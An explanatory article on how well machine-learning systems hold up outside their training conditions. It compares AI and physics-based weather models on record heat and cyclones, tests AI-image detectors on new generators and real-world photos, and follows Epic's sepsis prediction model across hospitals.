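Zhang and colleagues checked for the forecaster's dilemma. In one test they used only cases in which operational GraphCast and HRES had both predicted a record, whether or not one followed, and HRES was still more accurate. Selecting hot days also doesn't explain by itself why HRES was more accurate. If its single run were a random draw from the probabilities in the example, it would show 38°C on nine of every ten hot days, and its average shortfall would again be 5.4°C. The real HRES run was evidently either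 closer to the outcome than a random draw or helped by the way the researchers scored it.

Biegert and colleagues instead measured how much information each deterministic forecast contains. They used the same statistical method to convert every model's forecasts into probabilities, based on what happened after forecasts of each value. In the example, if a forecast of 38.6°C always goes with a 10% chance of 44°C, a user who knows this can infer the chance from the forecast. After the conversion, GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts in most settings, even at record thresholds. However, they fitted and tested the method on the same year, so the result shows the forecasts' potential, and nobody could have issued these probabilities at the time.

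### Probabilistic models on record heat

Weather services usually account for uncertainty by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different states or include random variations. If 5 of 50 forecasts exceed the heat record, the forecast probability of a new record is 10%. Newer AI models also produce ensembles. Each forecast is a separate possible future, so extreme heat in some of them isn't averaged with milder temperatures in the others.

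A standard measure for such forecasts is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is 10%, a forecast of 10% has an expected score of 0.09, compared with 0.10 for a forecast of 0% and 0.90 for a forecast of 100%. The average covers every day, whether or not a record fell, so forecasts that exaggerate the chance of a record can be expected to score worse.

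*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts of land temperatures in 2022, made up to five days ahead, from ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble and two Google DeepMind systems, WeatherGen (the operational form of GenCast) and WeatherNext 2. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for record heat was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. The physics-based ensemble missed 39% to 45% of records entirely, with every member too cool, while WeatherNext 2 missed 9% to 17%.

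London on 19 July 2022 was one such case. Both 36 and 12 hours ahead, every member of the physics-based ensemble predicted too low a temperature, while WeatherGen gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one recorded.

Part of the conventional system's problem was that its ensemble members were too alike. Weather services routinely correct this with statistics from past forecasts. When Wessel and colleagues applied a simple correction of this kind, the share of records the system missed fell to between 9% and 16%, but its Brier score was still worse than the AI models' because it now predicted records too often. Weather services use more elaborate corrections, so the AI models' lead over a finished public forecast may be smaller.

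Wessel and colleagues defined records by the years 1979 to 2017, but WeatherNext 2 had trained on data up to 2021, so some of the "records" may not have been new to it. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this by using 1979 to 2021 as the baseline. They tested WeatherNext 2 and three other AI ensembles (ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and a small version of GenCast) on heat, cold and wind in 2022, two to ten days ahead. Besides the Brier score, they used a score that also covers severity:

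∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz, over all z above the record u

F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature is at or below z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the actual temperature y is at or below z and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the Brier scores for every threshold above the record.

In forecasts two days ahead, the four AI systems were 18% to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble on record heat and 34% to 41% better on record cold. At ten days, their lead on record heat was only 2% to 10%. Three of the four were also 16% to 19% better on record wind at two days, but the small GenCast was 29% worse. On the most extreme winds at ten days, WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast were also slightly worse than the ensemble.

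WeatherNext 2's lead on heat was larger for records broken by a wide margin, the opposite of what we would expect if its forecasts were capped. For heat at least two standard deviations of local variability beyond the old record, its lead was 55% to 62% in two-day forecasts. But only 28 combinations of place and time were that extreme, and the physics-based ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred in ERA5. Even at the ordinary record threshold, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's lead came from days without a record, when it gave a record a lower probability than the physics-based ensemble did. On days when records fell, its forecasts were about 3% worse. This last comparison again selects days by their outcome, and fewer false alarms are a benefit. Still, the headline scores overstate the gain for someone who mainly needs to know that a record is coming.

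### Which version of the past counts as true

No instrument measures the temperature of a whole grid cell, so researchers check forecasts against a reconstruction. Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice and scored AI models against ERA5, but scored HRES against its own analysis, the starting state that ECMWF computes for each new HRES forecast. Wessel and colleagues found that, for 2022, ERA5 contained 622,799 cases of record heat and the HRES analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both.

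Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the deterministic test for 2020 and scored each model against both references. The table shows the errors of two-day forecasts on the records identified using ERA5.

| Records in 2020 | HRES against ERA5 | GraphCast against ERA5 | HRES against HRES analysis | GraphCast against HRES analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (°C) | 2.27 | 1.42 | 0.87 | 1.40 |
| Cold (°C) | 2.51 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
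| Wind (m/s) | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.16 | 1.51 |

HRES has the smaller error on heat, by 0.87°C to 1.42°C, when each model is scored against its own reference, but GraphCast's error is clearly smaller when both are scored against ERA5. Both comparisons use the same forecasts and the same selected records, so the ranking on heat and cold depends on the reference. On wind, HRES has the smaller error in both comparisons.

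The October results on heat are also sensitive to this choice. Against ERA5, the two systems that Wessel and colleagues tested lost much of their lead, and at some lead times the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records. The researchers therefore used measurements from 5,778 weather stations. Against these, WeatherNext 2 beat the physics-based ensemble on record heat by 10% for forecasts three days ahead and by 19% for forecasts three and a half days ahead. Even so, about half of the station records were hotter than any member of the AI ensembles had forecast, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. Some of these misses are unavoidable at this resolution, because a station can be hotter than the average of its grid cell.

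### Training without strong cyclones

All these tests use records for a particular place. London first reached 40°C in 2022, but Spain had reached it before, and the training data for a global model include many such days. Sun and colleagues tested a model on events with no precedent anywhere by removing the precedents from its training data.

The researchers used FourCastNet, an early AI weather model that needs little enough computing power to be retrained many times. Strong cyclones have low pressure at the centre, so from one training set they deleted every moment at which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. For a control set, they deleted the same amount of data at random but kept the strong cyclones. They made two more sets, one without strong cyclones in the western Pacific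 and the other without them in the North Atlantic. They trained five networks on each of these four sets and five on the full data, then tested all 25 on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all the forecasts from the full and control networks reached Category 5, which in ERA5 means a pressure below 970 hectopascals. The networks trained without strong cyclones predicted that Lee's pressure would stay above 980 hectopascals, making it a moderate Category 3 storm. When they started from a cyclone that was already stronger than any in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken. Yet they were about as good as the others at forecasting global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of strong ones, so the usual scores did not show this failure.

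Unlike the control networks, the failing networks were trained without examples of strong tropical cyclones. Both had equally little training data, so a shortage of data doesn't explain this failure. The forecaster's dilemma doesn't explain it either. All the networks had the same design and were scored the same way on the same storms, so any penalty for selecting extreme outcomes applied to all of them.

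What the networks learned from cyclones in one ocean carried over to another. Networks trained without strong western Pacific cyclones, but with strong ones from elsewhere, predicted that the Pacific test storms would intensify, and many of their forecasts showed pressures well below 970 hectopascals. On 3 of the 13 Pacific storms, they did about as well as the fully trained networks. The same held for the North Atlantic. This surprised the researchers because the inputs implicitly reveal the location, so a network could have learned patterns specific to one region.

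Storms outside the tropics did not help, although many have equally low pressure. They draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones run on heat released by condensing water, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two. The network needed examples of storms that work in the same way, not just storms with similar pressure. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted the extreme rainfall in Dubai in 2024 well, possibly because similar events had occurred in other regions.

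### The part of the claim that survives

Physics-based models are no longer generally better than AI models at forecasting record heat. Current AI ensembles match or beat the physics-based ensemble on most measures, although the evidence covers one year and depends partly on the reference used. It still makes sense not to treat a deterministic AI forecast as a guide to how hot the day could get. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026) also found that none of three recent AI models beat the ECMWF forecast on the low temperatures of heatwaves. When those lows stay high, people get no relief from the heat, which contributes to deaths.

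The claim is best supported for wind, and averaging is not the only cause. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested probabilistic models on tropical cyclones. The model behind WeatherNext 2 forecast the position of about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 better than the physics-based ensemble did, but its peak winds were too weak, while the ensemble's were within 10% of the reference. One likely reason is the training data, ERA5, which itself underestimates the strongest cyclone winds. By September 2026, Google DeepMind's system was also more accurate on hurricane tracks than the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center (Lowry, 2026, *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*). A coastal town could therefore get an accurate forecast of where a storm will land that underestimates how strong its winds will be.

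The more serious concern is how AI models handle events with no counterpart anywhere in the training data. The evidence for this concern comes mainly from the FourCastNet experiment. Nobody has repeated that experiment with the current ensembles, which are much more expensive to retrain, and good results on local records don't show how the models would handle such events. Neither the April study nor the October replies covered extreme rainfall. Zhang and colleagues recommend running AI and physics-based models side by side, which is also necessary in practice for most AI models because they still take their starting state from a physics-based system.

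## Detectors of AI-generated images faced with new generators

A detector is a specialised system that estimates the probability that a program made an image. Its developers can train it only on the output of existing generators, but generators change every few months. In CJR's *Do AI Detection Tools Work?* (2025), the computer scientist Siwei Lyu explains that detectors go out of date when their training data lack new types of image.

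### The traces a detector learns

To train a detector, developers collect and label photographs and generated images, then adjust a network until its output p is close to 1 for generated images and close to 0 for photographs. The usual loss is −log p for a generated image and −log(1 − p) for a photograph, so a confident mistake increases the loss far more than a hesitant one. The labels do not specify which features the network should use. It often relies on faint regularities that people can't see, and developers design some detectors to use a particular regularity.

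Upsampling leaves one such regularity. Many generators start from a small grid of numbers and enlarge it in steps, filling in new values from their neighbours. Suppose one row of the grid is 10, 24, 52 and the program fills each gap with the average of the values on either side. The enlarged row is 10, 17, 24, 38, 52, in which every second value lies halfway between its neighbours. Real generators use more complicated rules, but these can also leave a repeating pattern, such as a faint checkerboard.

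Some detectors examine noise, because the grain of a camera image differs from that of a generated one. Stable Diffusion and related generators compose an image in a compressed form, then use a decoder to turn it into pixels. Other detectors look for the marks this decoder leaves, which are similar whatever the picture shows.

These traces show how an image was generated, and the next generator may use a different method. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) trained an older detector called CNNSpot on images from version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion. It reached 99.8% accuracy on new images from that version and 99.6% on version 1.5. On images from VQDM, a generator with a different design, it scored 50.1%, about the same as guessing.

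A trace can also disappear from the output of a familiar generator. Rounding the enlarged row to the nearest ten gives 10, 20, 20, 40, 50, and neither of the filled-in values is still halfway between its neighbours. JPEG compression rounds off image detail in a more complex way, resizing recalculates the pixels, and a screenshot may involve both. Zhou and colleagues tested NPR, a detector that looks for upsampling patterns. It detected 74.9% of generated images in their original files, 8.3% after recapture from a screen or print, and 0.2% after transmission through a social media app. It also correctly identified 99.8% of the transmitted photographs, but only because it classified almost every image as a photograph.

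### Tests on images in circulation

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested detectors on fakes that people had shared on social media during 2024. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real item. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and no freely available detector scored above 0.58. Their AUC was on average 45% lower on images, 48% lower on audio and 50% lower on video than on the academic datasets originally used to test them.

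Those figures are for detectors as their developers released them. After fine-tuning on the new material, three open models reached 61% to 69% accuracy, while the best commercial detector reached 82%. Part of the remaining gap came from poor settings. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, tuned one of the open methods more carefully and raised its accuracy by 18 points to 81%. That method used a network already trained on a wide range of ordinary pictures.

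In February 2026 Zhou and colleagues extended the same idea with newer networks. They tested detectors on four collections of images from social media and internet forums, called Chameleon, WildRF, SocialRF and CommunityAI. Each accuracy figure below is the average of a detector's accuracy on photographs and its accuracy on generated images, so a detector that labels every image real scores 50%. For some methods, the published overall average differs slightly from the mean of the four columns.

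| Detector | Chameleon | WildRF | SocialRF | CommunityAI | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | 52.3% | 61.2% | 56.5% | 53.7% | 56.0% |
| CNNSpot | 55.4% | 62.5% | 56.5% | 54.1% | 57.1% |
| OMAT | 62.9% | 67.4% | 60.7% | 63.4% | 63.6% |
| DDA | 82.4% | 90.4% | 83.2% | 84.7% | 85.0% |
| Simple classifier on DINOv2 | 60.8% | 70.5% | 64.9% | 58.3% | 63.6% |
| Simple classifier on Perception Encoder | 95.9% | 83.6% | 86.1% | 97.1% | 89.9% |
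| Simple classifier on DINOv3 | 91.4% | 96.1% | 94.3% | 94.8% | 94.0% |

DINOv3 is a general-purpose vision model that learned from about 1.7 billion unlabelled web images. It converts any image x into a list of numbers h(x), its features, which describe what the image looks like. Zhou and colleagues left DINOv3 unchanged and added only the formula

p = σ(w · h(x) + b)

Here w weights each feature, b shifts the total, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusted only w and b, in two passes over photographs and Stable Diffusion 1.4 images.

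OMAT was the best specialised detector on the standard benchmark, scoring 94.6% against 96.4% for the DINOv3 classifier, but on the four collections the two were 30 points apart. DDA scored lower than OMAT on the benchmark, at 89.0%, but held up far better on the four collections. Its developers trained it on photographs passed through a generator's encoder and decoder, which taught it to recognise marks common to many generators.

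The comparison is somewhat unfair to the specialised detectors. All except DDA, which was used as its developers had trained it, were trained on images from a single old generator, whereas a company selling a detector would use images from many. But the simple classifiers were trained on the same narrow set, so their advantage must come from the networks they are built on.

### Generalisation or familiarity

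Zhou and colleagues attribute that advantage to the newer networks' training data. Generated pictures became common on the web from 2023, so a network trained on a recent copy of the web will have processed many of them, often with captions naming their source. Without training any classifier, they checked which words certain networks associated most closely with generated images. For a 2021 network, the best match was typically a word such as "portrait". For Perception Encoder, from 2025, it was "AI generated", or "midjourney_images" for 3,000 pictures from a Midjourney forum.

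DINOv3 learned without captions, so Zhou and colleagues compared it with a version of the same design trained on 493 million satellite images. On Chameleon, a classifier built on the satellite version recognised 94.8% of the photographs but only 12.1% of the generated images, while one built on the web version recognised 89.5% of the generated images. They conclude that detecting generated images depends on having trained on them, though they say they can't establish the cause without retraining the large models. The satellite version had also never been trained on faces, rooms or street scenes, so the test can't separate the effect of training on generated images from that of training on ordinary pictures.

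Other results in the study fit the explanation poorly. SigLIP 2 learned from images gathered in 2022, before most of the flood of AI-generated images, and it matched the fakes in Chameleon most closely with "genuine". Yet a simple classifier built on it averaged 82.2% on the four collections, better than every specialised detector except DDA. The original MetaCLIP, from 2023, associated the fakes with "AI generated", but the classifier built on it averaged only 65.4%, mainly because it labelled more than half of the real photographs as fake.

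A better test of generalisation is a generator released after the network was trained. Zhou and colleagues used AIGI-Now, a collection of images from recent systems such as GPT-4o and Google's Nano Banana. The DINOv3 classifier scored 86.4% there, and DDA, again the best specialised detector, scored 69.5%. MetaCLIP is older than these generators, yet its classifier scored 89.2%, so some of the ability does carry over to new generators. But images in the four collections were already circulating online, and some may have been in DINOv3's training data, so 94.0% could overstate its accuracy on images from future generators.

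Broad training included generated images as a class in the training distribution, much as the fifth concrete network covered all four materials. Further specialisation could undo the benefit. Fine-tuning Perception Encoder itself on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, instead of leaving it unchanged, reduced its accuracy on Chameleon from 95.9% to as low as 63.5%.

The DINOv3 classifier also has weaknesses. It detected 64.7% of generated images after they were recaptured from a screen or print. On photographs in which AI had altered only one region, it detected 45% to 61%, while the specialised detector Effort detected 77% to 80%. The researchers suspect that the DINOv3 classifier's features summarise the whole image, so the unaltered parts outweigh the edit. Missing such edits is a serious problem for news work, where a misleading picture is often a real photograph with one thing changed.

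### Real photographs judged fake

False alarms also do harm, because they let people dismiss real evidence. In *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) ran 15 authentic photographs related to the war in Iran through five commercial detectors. Ten of the 75 verdicts (13.3%) were "AI-generated", and six of those came from one tool. The companies blamed factors including resizing, compression and blur, which are all common in pictures from conflict zones. Fifteen photographs are too few to rank the products, but the test showed a trade-off. Sightengine raised no false alarms but caught only 5 of 15 photographs that had been altered with AI to change their meaning, while AI or Not caught all 15 and raised one false alarm.

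Even a much lower error rate would be hard for a newsroom to manage. *How fake images from Iran misled media outlets* (Baig and Kietzmann, 2026) reports that the German broadcaster DW has received an average of 140,000 agency images a day since the start of 2026. The DINOv3 classifier wrongly flagged at least 5% of the photographs in each of the four collections. At that rate, DW would get about 7,000 false alarms a day, and unless fakes were common, most alarms would be wrong (the share of alarms that are correct is called the positive predictive value).

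### The White House arrest photograph

On 22 January 2026 the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had posted a picture of the same scene in which Levy Armstrong looked composed. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) describes how the newsroom tried to find out whether AI had altered the White House version.

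The reporters checked for SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's generators add to their images. Google tells the public to do this by asking its chatbot, Gemini. The reporters uploaded the White House picture, a cropped copy of it and Noem's version. Gemini answered that the first two were probably made or modified with Google's AI, citing SynthID, and that Noem's appeared to be the original. The Intercept reported this as confirmed.

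Google then said it could not reproduce the result, so the reporters asked Gemini again. This time it did not mention SynthID and called the crying picture "an authentic photograph". It also described Levy Armstrong as stoic, a description that fitted only the other picture. In a third test, less than an hour later, Gemini said a SynthID check showed the image was not made with Google's AI.

The second answer was certainly wrong, and the first and third cannot both be right. Evidence from outside the tool showed that the picture was doctored. Noem's version showed a different face in the same scene, Levy Armstrong's lawyer had been present and said she was not crying, and the White House did not dispute the alteration, replying that "the memes will continue". It is still unknown whether Google's AI made the change, because the reporters had no separate way to read the watermark and Google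 did not explain the discrepancy.

This failure was different from NPR's. A watermark reader looks for a signal that a company added on purpose, rather than relying on traces of generation. But the reporters got the reading through a chatbot, which can fail separately. In July, *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results* (Schenk, 2026) showed that Gemini repeated its verdict on the first file in a chat for every later one, so a real photograph uploaded after a fake could be labelled fake. Google fixed that fault within the month. The fault would not obviously explain The Intercept's first result, because Gemini gave different verdicts on files in the same chat.

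The trace-based detector Hive gave a similarly misleading result for a video of Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu in a café, which he posted to disprove rumours of his death. Social media users circulated the result, which put the likelihood that the video was AI-generated at 96.9%. Blachez and colleagues report that a filter or light edit had apparently blurred the background. Comparison with other pictures of the same café confirmed that the video was real.

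### What provenance records can add

A provenance record is information about where a file came from, such as a watermark or the details a camera saves with each photograph. If a reliable detector finds a company's watermark in an image, that is strong evidence that the company's AI was used to create or edit it. In July 2026, fact-checkers at Snopes used a watermark to expose a fake picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026).

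The absence of a watermark proves much less than its presence. The image may have come from another company's generator, and as of July 2026 Gemini could recognise only content from Google's own tools. Editing can also prevent a tool from detecting a watermark. *Meta's detection tool fails to identify photos* (Sarwar, 2026) describes a Reuters test in which Meta's tool missed more than half of the images from Meta's own generator after simple cropping.

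A watermark also does not mean that the scene is false. A genuine photograph of Representative Ro Khanna and his father watching football carried an AI watermark because someone had blurred parts of it for privacy, as Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) explains. An unedited version resolved the doubt. In October Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's tool had labelled five politicians' images as made or edited with AI, which the people who posted them denied. Google updated the tool after the investigation.

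Camera records are most useful when other evidence agrees with them. In August 2025, police in Dhaka declared that a photograph of an officer grabbing a student's face was AI-made, citing "close observation" but no detector. In *BUET student’s face-grabbing photo not made with AI*, Islam reports obtaining one photographer's original file, which recorded the camera model and a time of 2:50 p.m. A second photographer's file, shot from another angle, recorded the same time, and television footage matched the scene. Anyone with the right software can alter the time in one file, but faking two photographers' accounts and a broadcast would be much harder.

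A supplier's good reputation does not guarantee that its pictures are authentic. In March 2026 the Dutch news agency ANP removed about 1,000 pictures related to Iran because it suspected that some had been manipulated with AI. The Iranian agency SalamPix had supplied such pictures to a French agency, which passed them on to others, and DW and Der Spiegel published some. Baig and Kietzmann point to visible errors in them, including mismatched shoes and lettering that belongs to no language.

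## Hospital prediction tools moved to new hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model is a program that estimates each hospital patient's risk of developing sepsis. Epic Systems supplies it as part of the patient-records software that many American hospitals use. The company released the first version in 2018 and a revised one in 2022, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). By August 2025, 731 hospitals were running the revised version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original. Researchers tested the original on patients from a hospital that had played no part in building it, a procedure called external validation. It performed much worse than Epic had reported. The change of hospital explains only part of that gap, because the researchers also applied a stricter standard for what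 counts as a useful prediction.

### From a patient's record to an alert

Epic built the first version from the records of three healthcare organisations. The inputs include demographic details, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. The model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. It recalculates the score about every 15 minutes, using any new data staff have entered.

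Each hospital sets the threshold score that triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more patients with sepsis but causes more false alarms. In Epic's own tests, 16% of alerts were correct at a threshold of 4%, and 50% were correct at a threshold of 40%, according to CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk* (2019). *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and that Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, chose 6.

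### The Michigan test of 2021

In 2021 University of Michigan researchers published what they described as the first independent validation of Epic's sepsis prediction model. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%). The model's AUC for distinguishing patients with sepsis from the rest was 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that Epic's documentation gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83.

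At the threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, 18% of the total. It caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Even if staff had responded only to each patient's first alert, they would have had to evaluate eight people to find one case, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

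Epic replied that Michigan's threshold was low, which suits a team that wants to check many patients, and that the study had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. A higher threshold would have meant fewer false alarms, but the model would have missed more than 67% of cases. It also could not have improved the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

The researchers and Epic also drew opposite conclusions from the 183 patients whom the model had flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time. The researchers saw them as only 7% of the sepsis cases, while Epic told TechTarget that the model would probably have identified 183 people who might otherwise have been missed. Both descriptions are fair. Finding each of these patients would have meant checking about 38 flagged hospitalisations.

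### Why most alarms are false

The share of alarms that are correct, the positive predictive value, depends on how common the condition is as well as on the tool. Let π be the share of patients who have the condition, s the sensitivity (the share of those patients whom the tool flags) and c the specificity (the share of the other patients whom it correctly leaves alone). Correct alarms then make up sπ of all patients and false alarms make up (1 − c)(1 − π), so

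PPV = sπ / (sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π))

Suppose a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity is used on 1,000 patients, 20% of whom have the condition. It flags 160 of the 200 who are ill and 80 of the 800 who are not, so 160 of 240 alarms are correct, or 67%. If only 2% have the condition, it flags 16 of the 20 who are ill and 98 of the 980 who are not, so 16 of 114 alarms are correct, or 14%. The tool still tells the two groups apart equally well, so this is a pure case of label shift.

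In the odds form of the same formula, an alarm multiplies the odds of illness by s/(1 − c), which is 8 for this tool. If one patient in 50 is ill, the multiplier would have to be 49 for half the alarms to be correct. To reach that with 80% sensitivity, the tool could raise false alarms for only about 1.6% of healthy patients. At Michigan the multiplier was about 1.9, so an alert raised a patient's chance of having sepsis from 7% to 12%.

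Using a tool only on patients who are more likely to be ill can reduce false alarms. In *An artificial intelligence (AI) tool achieved high diagnostic accuracy*, Cheng (2026) describes a study by Bhargava and colleagues of a different sepsis tool, which performed well in adults with suspected infection. However, a tool used this way can't find patients whose infection nobody has suspected.

### Alerts that tell the doctor nothing

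A correct alert is of little use if the doctor is already treating the patient for sepsis. The first Epic model was prone to such alerts because its inputs included antibiotic orders. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, and the order raises the patient's score. Researchers call this label leakage, meaning that the inputs contain information about the outcome the model is meant to predict. Jenna Wiens, who worked on the 2024 study with Kamran, suspected that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*.

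To measure the effect, Kamran and colleagues scored the model on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine from 2018 to 2020, with three different cut-off times. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician had recognised possible sepsis. A blood culture tests for microbes, and lactate rises when the body is under severe strain. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

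| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also came before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. Label leakage could explain the fall, but so could having less information about the patient early in a stay. The researchers therefore built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's model fell by 0.15, so the simple model's drop of 0.09 suggests that more than half of the decline came from the harder task and the rest from reliance on what clinicians had done.

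These results also change how the 2021 figures should be read, because distribution shift alone can't explain the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. The hospital and the model were the same in all three rows, yet the AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.62 only because the researchers stopped counting late scores. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said the company's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition.

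The first model's performance does depend on the hospital, though. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that a comparison of nine hospitals, covering more than 800,000 patient encounters, found that the model did worse where sepsis, multiple illnesses and cancer were more common. Good warnings would be most useful in those hospitals.

### The revised model in six hospital systems

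The 2022 version uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. A hospital can also fine-tune the model on data from its own past patients, so that the training data include the local population. In an early test in 2025, in the emergency department of a single hospital, the new version had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the original.

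Three broader evaluations followed in 2026, each covering inpatient stays and emergency visits at several hospitals. Wong and colleagues tested fine-tuned versions in four hospital systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a version trained locally at Mass General Brigham. Of the three, only *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the model without local training, at Tufts Medicine. The table gives results per hospital visit, and its sepsis rates omit the cases each study excluded.

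| Hospital system | Visits | Sepsis rate | AUC | Threshold | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 32,642 | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 60% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 36,211 | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 60% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 54,420 | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 60% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 103,818 | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 60% | 20% |
| Mass General Brigham | 198,494 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 9 | 82% | 11% |
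| Tufts Medicine | 31,951 | 3.3% | 0.86 | 25 | 62% | 14.5% |

The new version is clearly better than the original, which had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values of 7% to 14% on the same patients in the first four systems. But the same score still means different things in different hospital systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory needed one of 37, so Michigan would miss many more cases if it used Emory's threshold. MetroHealth had the highest AUC and the fewest false alarms per patient without sepsis, but a smaller share of its alerts was correct than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

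The model also works less well on the sickest patients. At Mass General Brigham, its AUC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone has abnormal readings. Some patients also deteriorate before the model can score them reliably. In the first hour it needs a blood count to do so, and Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour before a count was available. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, and including them would have lowered the share of cases the model flagged there in advance from 60% to at most about 42%.

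Tuttle and colleagues show that results per visit also overstate the model's performance. For patients with sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else they used the highest score of the whole stay. Patients without sepsis often went home within hours, which left little time for a false alarm. Staff, however, receive alerts one at a time during a stay. When the researchers instead checked every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every correct one.

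Many hospitals silence further alerts for a while after the first. In the Tufts data, silencing alerts for eight hours reduced the AUC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later alerts that would have been correct. At Mass General Brigham, the locally trained model had an AUC of 0.84 over the same eight-hour horizon. Local training may explain some of the difference, but the two studies calculated AUC differently.

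### How early is early enough

The revised model depends much less on what clinicians have already done. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC in the four systems fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. The alerts were live in these hospitals, so an alert could have prompted the orders that later confirmed it. Sepsis rates did not change after the switch to the new version, so such an effect is unlikely to have been large.

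Staff at Mass General Brigham could not see the scores, so the scores could not influence treatment. The AUC did not fall when the analysis was limited to scores from before the first culture or antibiotic order, but it dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when limited to scores from before the first lactate order. Dutta and colleagues nevertheless conclude that performance did not decline significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis. That seems too generous, although another accuracy measure, which depends on how common sepsis is, rose under the lactate restriction. The restriction probably changed which patients were being compared.

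The definition of sepsis that all three studies used, Sepsis-3, creates a further problem. In the records, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only after a clinician has ordered a culture and antibiotics. The correct answers in the training data therefore partly reflect what clinicians did, and a patient whose sepsis nobody treated is not counted as a case.

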